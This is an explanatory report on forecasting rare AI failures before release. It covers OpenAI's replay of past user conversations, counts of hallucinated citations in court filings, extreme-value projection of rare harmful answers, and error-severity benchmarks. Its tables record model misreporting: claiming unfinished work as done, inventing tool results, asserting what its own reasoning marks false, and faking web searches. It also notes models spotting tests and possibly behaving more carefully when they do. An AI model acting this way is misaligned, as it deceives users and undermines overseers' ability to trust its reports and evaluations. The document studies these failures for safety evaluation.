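OpenAI's *deployment simulation* avoids imitation by starting from conversations that people had with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. They draw recent conversations at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
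2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automatic audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions counts each listed kind, which gives a forecast of how common it will be after release.
5. Once the model is in use, the researchers run the same grader on its real traffic and compare.

The researchers tested their forecasts on four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, covering about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real traffic, although OpenAI had already released the model.

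Replay was better than hard prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. The hard prompts are ones on which earlier models misbehaved, and OpenAI keeps a set of them for each of nine kinds of prohibited content. Three changes of model therefore gave 27 comparisons. Replay got the direction right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the hard prompts in seven, which is little better than chance.

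Replay was less successful when compared with simply assuming that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, so the old rates predicted them well.

Some of the categories are close to hallucination. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
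|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claims to have finished work it hasn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

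The rate of invented tool results more than tripled between the two models, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. In the first row, which Williams and colleagues call "Fabricated Facts", replay predicted that the rate would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth. The forecast for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the cause of such forecast errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the rates seen in actual use, so any difference must come from the test environment rather than from a change in what users ask. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

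The *GPT-5.6 System Card* uses replay to forecast rates of prohibited content from GPT-5.6 Sol, including 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer categories. OpenAI measured this error by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, so it shows how well the simulation reproduces the product but excludes any error from forecasting a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

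Chance alone produces large relative errors for rare categories. At a true rate of 8.6 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 turns would usually contain 3 to 14 cases. OpenAI found that most of the larger errors were about the size that chance would produce.

The audit for unlisted misbehavior addresses the long tail more directly. It found no new kind of misbehavior in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample of that size would give a limit of about 0.4 per 100,000 for a single named type. Their limit is nearly seven times as high because they assume that the audit is certain to detect a new kind only after it appears ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once.

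The assumption about the audit has limited support. The audit's one known success involves a model using the browser as a calculator, a behavior that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Researchers ran the audit on a simulation of that release after the fact and found that it would have caught the behavior. But the behavior was fairly common and had an odd, recognizable pattern, so an audit that catches it could still miss an error that looks like an ordinary sentence.

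### What a forecast of hallucinations would need

OpenAI's published forecasts cover only a narrow part of hallucination. The "Fabricated Facts" category includes a statement only if the model's written reasoning indicates that it is false, so a wrong date without such an indication doesn't count. This category accounted for 0.3% of answers in GPT-5.4's traffic, while 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in the earlier test contained a major factual error. The comparison is rough because the models and graders differ, but it suggests that models make most of their errors without indicating in their reasoning that the statement is false.

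A replay test for all hallucinations would need a grader that checks claims against evidence, because an invented date, unlike harassment, can't be recognized from the answer alone. OpenAI already has a tool of this kind, since the grader for the GPT-5 system card could search the web. However, web search is least likely to settle claims about obscure subjects.

The test would also have to reproduce what the model could look up. If a user asked about a train strike in March and the test replays the question in May, a live search will return different pages. Williams and colleagues had some success simulating tools for programming work, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They used a language model to simulate the tools, with aids such as a copy of the code as it stood at the time. Another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids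 and 49.5% of the time with all of them, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing. Simulated search results are less suitable for testing facts, because the simulator can hallucinate too. Saved copies of the pages that the original search returned would be better, but the new model may search for something else.

Replaying a single answer misses errors that build up over a conversation. The earlier answers in a replayed conversation come from the old model, so the new model's own mistakes can't carry over into its later answers. In HalluHard, models often repeated wrong references from their own earlier answers. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting other kinds of misbehavior.

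Sample size would be less of a problem for hallucinations than for harassment, because hallucinations are much more common. About 10,000 graded responses would be enough to measure their prevalence, but not to find the rare types.

A model is also less likely to recognize replayed conversations as a test than it is benchmarks. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether material came from a test or from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the material from every kind of benchmark as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were close to those for real ones. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, a benchmark will underestimate how often it hallucinates, and replay should largely avoid this problem.

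### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court documents that cite cases invented by a chatbot. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. The company Vaquill AI recorded 2,184 on October 10, 1,492 of them in the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by late November.

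These totals count cases, not individual errors. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, Charlotin records ten fabricated citations, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

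Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The total rose by 150 between October 10 and late November, but Robert reports only 117 cases for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that lawyers are not simply using AI less. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rises and cases fall, the error rate per filing may well be dropping. But most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, and a survey of trainees provides little evidence about their use of AI. Calculating the error rate would require the number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody records.

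The errors may also have become harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements. These last longer, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*. A wholly invented case is the easiest error to catch because a search for it finds nothing, but if the case is real and doesn't support the argument, somebody has to read the decision to notice.

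An error enters Charlotin's database only if the person filing the document misses it, an opponent or judge catches it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose that courts receive 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 real cases cited for the wrong point. If a quarter of the invented cases and 2% of the miscited ones reach the database, it will contain 250 of the first and 20 of the second, a ratio of more than twelve to one between two errors that are equally common.

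*A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most frequent type of hallucination in decisions up to December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. One would expect this ranking if courts notice some types more easily than others, but it could also reflect how often chatbots produce each type.

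Costly errors are over-represented too. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check every citation, and a judge can impose a fine. But someone who asks a chatbot about a landlord's notice period and moves out a month too early may never learn that the answer was wrong. Even in legal work, opponents have no reason to complain about arguments that quietly hurt the client, which Hicks counts among AI's mistakes.

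The database is also a poor basis for comparing models. Most decisions don't identify the tool. In a Stanford CIS analysis of cases involving lawyers up to October 2025, half of the cases with an identified tool involved some version of ChatGPT, but that may only be because many lawyers use it. In a few cases, it isn't certain that anyone used AI. In 2023, an Australian court found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, and could only suggest that a program such as ChatGPT had perhaps helped him.

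The total also depends on which cases are counted. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached his hundredth British case in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, while Charlotin generally leaves out mere allegations.

Incident reports are much better than graded samples for discovering that a type of error exists, because they come from far more use than anyone could grade. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 7% chance of appearing in a random sample of 700,000, but if it makes someone lose a lawsuit, it may well appear in a court decision. Test builders then need only that one report to write items that target the failure. Reports work best for severe, visible errors, and random samples work best for common ones. Neither works well for errors that are rare and hard to notice.

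### Conversations that nobody can check

Even OpenAI doesn't examine all of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, programming sessions and requests made through other companies' software. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

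These exclusions protect people's privacy, but they remove much of the use in which a wrong answer could be expensive. A law firm is more likely to submit its contracts through a business account than a personal one, and a user who wants a summary of a long report will usually attach it. Errors in answers based on a supplied document may therefore be under-represented, and a type of error confined to business accounts would not appear at all.

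Traffic also changes while researchers are studying it. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. A sample from a single week can therefore give a poor estimate of the rate for the month, even if it is precise for that week.

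User reports have a different weakness. People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when it is wrong. A developer could estimate how many major errors go unreported by having experts grade a random sample of answers, then checking which of the errors users had flagged. If the experts found major errors in 480 of 10,000 answers, and users had flagged 12 of those 480, users would be reporting about one major error in 40. Calculating this rate separately for each type of error, such as invented references or wrong dates, would show which types users tend not to report.

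Outside researchers have no access to these logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and over-represents heavy users, so these results are better than one might expect.

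Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning. Without it, the average error on categories such as "Fabricated Facts" rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. For ordinary hallucinations, the reasoning should matter less, because a grader can compare the answer with published sources. An outside group could therefore run such a test today, at least for short conversations without files.

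Outsiders can't check the developer's own figures. The registered plan for the GPT-5.4 study gave the earlier rate of "Fabricated Facts" as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error made replay seem slightly better on average than assuming no change, when it was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues found the mistake and published the correction, but nobody without access to ChatGPT's logs could have found it.

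## Projecting from a small test to rare and severe errors

When a replay of old conversations turns up no failures of a given kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate, but the true rate could be close to that limit or thousands of times lower. We can learn more from a test if each item yields a number, such as the probability that a question leads to a failure or the severity of the failure, instead of a pass or a fail.

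### The chance that a question goes wrong

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question well 999 times and badly the thousandth time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a particular behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. Two queries can both pass a test even if the model fails on one 1% of the time and on the other once in a billion times.

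Testing a model on one answer per request can miss harmful answers that it gives only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it answered each one once, using its most probable words. When it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

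The most direct way to estimate a query's elicitation probability is to sample many answers and count the failures, but this is slow. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, from the probabilities a model computes for every possible next word. This method misses answers that give the same information in other words.

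### Extending the line

The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is a query's elicitation probability. If one query in n has a probability of at least Q(n), the assumption gives

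−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−d),

where C and d are constants. Every tenfold increase in n then divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which makes a straight line on a suitable graph. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −3 to −2, so a tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 (any base gives the same ratio). Dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts.

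| One query in | −log₁₀ of the probability | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 12.9% | forecast |

If the same pattern also holds for the less risky queries, a pass/fail test of 1,000 queries has only about a 7% chance of containing a failure, while 100,000 queries will produce about seven failures. A developer could learn that failures are almost certain after release from a test that had none.

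But the forecast is sensitive to chance. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 29%. If its probability were 0.5%, the forecast would fall to 4%. Fitting ten points instead of two helps somewhat, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries are in the test.

They chose the Gumbel pattern because a model's prediction error falls in a regular way with more training, and searching through more queries for the riskiest one is a little like training. This analogy makes the straight line worth trying, but only experiments can show whether it fits.

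### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude models from 2024 on 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

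Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts came that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

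The forecasts were much closer in a smaller experiment, with up to 10,000 queries, where the researchers estimated probabilities by repeated sampling. They were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not grow. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was also above 50% three quarters of the time.

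Repeated sampling can require more answers than the deployment itself. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% needs about 10,000 answers to produce ten failures. Doing this for 1,000 queries takes 10 million answers, a hundred times as many as the 100,000-query deployment in the example. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples for queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

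Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by using *importance sampling*. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each bad answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. If the altered model misbehaves half the time, and each bad answer is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's failure probability is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of this size from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies similar reweighting to the questions, drawing more of them from areas where a model tends to fail.

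### The same kind of queries, only more of them

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they study a change in the number of queries, not in their kind. The assumption held in their experiments because they split one pool of machine-written queries into a test set and a deployment set. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but warn that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model.

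Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is farther down. Such a prediction can fail because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings from above that layer can't be used to detect it. The risks of a chatbot used mostly by students could change just as abruptly if a hospital starts using it.

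The straight line may depend on the choice of queries. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that it may reflect differences in harmfulness between the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's answers. If so, a line fitted to queries from one generator is weak evidence about queries from another.

Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but their test was fairly easy. They wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly split the 7,725 queries into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had a paraphrase in the test set. Risk still varied widely between wordings. For one request, a mild rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

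### Hallucinations that happen every time

Jones and colleagues mostly studied models trained to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful answer was a rare exception, whereas a hallucination is often the model's usual answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 further samples. If an answer appears 15 times out of 15, we can be 95% confident that the model gives it at least 82% of the time. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

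*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding prompts containing traps, such as packages that don't exist. Eleven prompts fooled all 17 models, and 33 fooled at least 16. For many models, the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given prompt produces a hallucination) in such a test is probably already close to 100%, so there is no higher maximum to forecast. A developer would learn more from the share of questions on which the model usually hallucinates, and an ordinary random sample is enough to estimate that.

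Projection is more promising for a narrow and unusual kind of hallucination. Suppose a medical chatbot almost always gives correct doses but occasionally moves a decimal point. A tester could take dosing questions from real use, estimate the chance of a tenfold error on each, and extrapolate from those estimates. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues tried such a forecast, though Angell and colleagues estimated hallucination probabilities for single queries. They found importance sampling at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for the same number of answers, but they used only two small models and 20 leading questions chosen because they might provoke false answers.

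### Measuring errors like earthquakes

A tester can also estimate the chance of rare, severe events by raising the severity threshold in steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to answers that are far too long. Suppose 10% of prompts produce more than 500 words. The tester makes small changes to those prompts, keeps the variants that still exceed 500 words, and finds that 10% of these exceed 1,000. If another round starting from that 10% finds that 10% of the variants kept exceed 2,000, the estimated chance of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. The results varied greatly with the source of the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of prevalence.

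*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measures the severity of factual errors. A language model wrote 10,000 questions in eight fields, many designed to provoke invented answers, and 21 models with public weights answered them. Each answer received a score from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and the wrong law in answer to a legal question scores 3. An invented statute or court case, stated without any sign of doubt, scores 4.

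Wang summarizes each model's scores with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, each additional point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. If b is 0.5, it makes them only about three times rarer, so a small b means a heavy tail of severe errors.

The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B. Both have an error rate of about 58.6%, but DeepSeek's slope is 0.655 and Ministral's is 1.122, and the confidence intervals for the slopes do not overlap. DeepSeek did not make more severe errors in the paper's own counts, from about 4,000 answers per model, although its lower slope implies that it should. The table gives these counts per million answers, along with those for two other models.

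| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Mistral-Medium-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 58.7% | 58.6% | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Slope b | 0.655 | 1.122 | 1.052 | 0.906 |
| Severity 2.0 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 | 56,278 | 160,566 |
| Severity 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 | 10,755 | 18,177 |
| Severity 3.0 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 | 3,252 | 7,574 |
| Severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 | 250 | 505 |

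DeepSeek and Ministral each gave 17 answers with errors of severity 3 or higher, and DeepSeek made fewer errors below that level. The slopes differ so much mainly because Wang fits each model's line from a different starting point. DeepSeek's line starts at a severity of 0.5, which includes trivial errors, while Ministral's starts at 2.5. If both lines start at 0.5, Ministral's slope is 0.534, which makes its tail heavier than DeepSeek's. If both start at 2.5, the counts in the table give DeepSeek a slope of about 0.93, and chance could explain the difference from Ministral's 1.122.

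There is better evidence for the broader claim that models with similar error rates can differ in how many severe errors they make. Wang also compared the raw counts of answers at severity 3 and above for pairs of models whose error rates were within five percentage points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang found significant differences in 58 pairs. Qwen3-Next-80B, with 13 such answers, and Mistral-Medium-3, with 30, are a clearer example than the pair in the headline.

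### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Expected harm is the error rate multiplied by the average harm per error. Suppose an error below severity 2 costs $1, one from 2 up to 3 costs $10, and one of 3 or more costs $1,000. A million answers then cost:

- Qwen3-Next-80B: $0.54 million + $0.53 million + $3.25 million = $4.3 million
- Mistral-Medium-3: $0.43 million + $1.53 million + $7.57 million = $9.5 million

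Mistral's errors cost more than twice as much, although its error rate is slightly lower. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's errors cost $5.4 million and Ministral's $5.7 million, so DeepSeek does slightly less harm despite its supposedly heavier tail.

The result depends heavily on how much harm each kind of error is assumed to do, and a severity scale doesn't provide those amounts. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) weights text recognition errors by severity and treats the steps of its scale as equally spaced. On Wang's scale, equal spacing would make one invented statute as bad as four wrong middle names.

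Harm can also depend on facts that appear nowhere in the answer. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five recent models and found that 3.6–5.0% of the software packages they mentioned didn't exist. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, in one case with malware. Installing that package could compromise a computer, while trying to install most of the others would only produce an error message. A grader that reads only the program can't tell these cases apart.

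### Small errors as a guide to large ones

Seismologists use frequent small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur. Wang tested a similar projection from mild errors to severe ones by fitting each model's slope to its errors on easy questions and using it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were all too low. Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, an increase that could not have been predicted from the easy ones. The problem of different distributions therefore also arises within a single benchmark.

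Mild and severe errors also tend to differ in kind. When three people classified the errors in a sample of answers, 71% of the mildest were failures to recall a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were recall failures and 39% were fabrications. Counting a model's wrong dates may therefore be of little help in predicting how often it will invent a court case.

Projections also depend on the assumed shape of the tail, and the Gutenberg–Richter line was the best fit for only four of the 21 models. Conclusions can even reverse depending on where the fit starts. Larger models tend to have heavier tails with Wang's usual starting point, which varies by model, but lighter tails when the start is fixed at 1.5.

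### Who decides how bad an error is

Wang used two language models to score each answer, and a third when their scores differed by more than a point. Their agreement was modest, at 0.55 for the averaged scores, where 1 is perfect. Three people scored 519 answers, and agreement for their averaged scores was 0.85. Ranking 15 models by slope gave similar orders whether the scores came from people or language models.

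Agreement on rankings is not enough to estimate how often severe errors occur. In a pilot study of 100 answers, a human expert gave a score of 3 or higher to only 22% of the answers that the model graders scored that high. If that share holds in general, only about seven of the 30 Mistral-Medium-3 errors graded as severe were actually severe. The graders caught every error that the expert considered this severe, but the reported percentages imply that the pilot contained only two.

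Consistent grading can still be wrong. For *HALAS* (2026), GPT-4o mini rated the severity of each speech-recognition hallucination five times. Its ratings mostly agreed, but they would also agree if it made the same mistake every time. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared model graders with 25 students on errors in image descriptions. On a 100-point scale, the students scored descriptions with the wrong clothing color about 16 points lower than those with the wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two almost the same.

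### A detector for every forecast

Jones and colleagues had to specify each behavior, down to a sentence or keyword, before they could estimate its probability. A developer can use Churilov's check of package names to project how many nonexistent packages a model will suggest in a million programs, provided the requests stay similar, but can't use it to project any other kind of error.

A severity grader can count severe errors even of types that nobody has named, as long as it recognizes that the answers are wrong. A developer can then read those answers to find out what went wrong. But for errors that did not occur in the test, a projection can at most estimate their number. For example, if a model later starts inventing safety certificates for electrical appliances, a projection from its earlier errors will not identify appliances as the problem.

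## Fixed, repeated and regenerated tests

A fixed test set that represents real use well when published will gradually become less representative as usage changes. Suppose a set covers the kinds of requests that make up 80% of traffic, and each quarter, kinds it doesn't contain replace 5% of the traffic it still covers. After two years, the set covers 0.8 × 0.95⁸, or about 53%, of traffic.

Benchmark builders can correct an existing set of questions, write new questions for each test, or ask chatbots the same questions every day. These methods solve different problems, but none makes the chosen questions a representative sample of what people ask.

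### Questions that GPT-4 got wrong

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a fixed set of 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company collected them. An annotator wrote a question with one short answer, linked to a web page that supported the answer, and read the responses of four OpenAI models, usually all versions of GPT-4. If none of the four responses was wrong, the annotator had to write another question. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two annotators' answers agreed.

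This rule favors questions that GPT-4 often got wrong. If each of the four answers is wrong with probability h, independently of the others, the question passes with probability 1 − (1 − h)⁴. A question that the models miss half the time has a 94% chance of passing, and one they miss 5% of the time has a 19% chance.

The first scores were therefore low. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and o1-preview 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used to select the questions, answered 29% correctly and abstained on 35%. Wei and colleagues took Claude's result as a sign that the questions were hard for leading models in general.

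### How SimpleQA has aged

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked for questions whose answers would not change over time and that a model could have known by the end of 2023. This keeps the reference answers valid, but it excludes later events and facts that change, such as tax rates. SimpleQA therefore can't detect when a model gives an outdated tax rate.

Developers may also train models on published questions, deliberately or not. The research group Epoch AI ran a revised version of the test and says on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Training on similar material can also raise a score. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model trained on a list of those dates could gain up to 2.7 percentage points without having seen the test.

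Flawed questions matter more as models improve. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions have a wrong or disputed reference answer, or more than one right answer. One has two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. If a model fails all the flawed questions, they make up 5% of its failures when it answers 40% of the set correctly, and 30% when it answers 90% correctly.

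### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. The table shows how many questions remained after each step and how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on them. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
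|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for some numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
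| Remove questions that three older models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Correcting the questions and the grading made the test easier, and the last step made it harder again to leave developers room for improvement. The final score is almost the same as the first only because these changes canceled out. A score of 55.6 therefore depends heavily on how hard the builders wanted the test to be.

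Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) as ambiguous or conflicting, four times the original estimate of 3%. They may have applied stricter standards, but the rate was probably also higher because they had earlier favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Good models tend to be marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

Selecting questions that particular models fail can also put those models and their close relatives at a disadvantage. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. GPT-5's score rose by 1.8 points, which could be chance, and o4-mini's rose by 2.9. Some of these differences may come from other changes to the set, but the pattern suggests that a newer model with different weaknesses will do better on such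 questions than earlier models' results imply. The builders may also have discarded questions that the newer model would fail.

One aim of the first step was to make the questions representative of topics users might ask about. Removing 118 Colombian municipalities helps, but Haas and colleagues did not compare the remaining topics with any record of users' requests.

By December 2025, scores on SimpleQA Verified had risen from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025). AA-Omniscience scores also rose during 2026, which shows that models have kept improving at recalling facts. Models that can search the web already scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified in 2025, so that test is useful only for measuring what a model remembers.

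### New questions from the same recipe

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, prevent models from memorizing test questions by generating new ones for each test. In the main task, PreciseWikiQA, they do this in four steps:

1. They sort 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, based on how central each page is in the network of links. This is a rough measure of how often its content appears in training text.
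2. They draw 500 pages at random from each level and one section from each page.
3. A language model writes a question that the section answers, then separately writes the reference answer.
4. The model under test answers from memory, and another model grades it.

A second task, LongWiki, uses 250 prompts that require answers of at least a paragraph, and checks each claim in the answers against Wikipedia. The third, NonExistentRefusal, uses prompts about invented animals, medicines, shops and other things, and measures how often a model describes them as if they were real.

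HalluLens defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given, so an outdated answer that matches the training data doesn't count. Wikipedia suits this definition because nearly every developer trains models on it.

The published results are for models from 2024. On PreciseWikiQA, GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong.

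Bang and colleagues report that scores had an average standard deviation of less than 1.01% over three runs, and that the models kept their relative order. Chance differences in which questions were drawn would produce about this much variation. GPT-4o attempted about 4,800 of the 5,000 questions, so the standard deviation of its hallucination rate from this source alone should be about 0.7 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, which attempted only about 850, it should be 1.7 points. The result is good evidence that one generated set can replace another. But any large random draw from an unchanging source would give similarly stable scores, whether or not the source resembled what people ask.

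Regenerating a test's questions changes neither their source nor their form. After a hundred tests, PreciseWikiQA would have used half a million questions, all about facts in the same 44,754 pages and all with answers of at most ten words. None would be a request to compare two tenancy agreements, so a type of error that occurs only in such comparisons could not appear in any set.

A test can also use new source material each time. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on current news from six regional BBC services, which no model could have seen in training. In that test, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, although only one of the six services publishes in English. Some days' news is harder than others', so a model tested in March and another tested in June face different tests. A test made only of news also leaves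 out most of what people ask.

### The same questions every day

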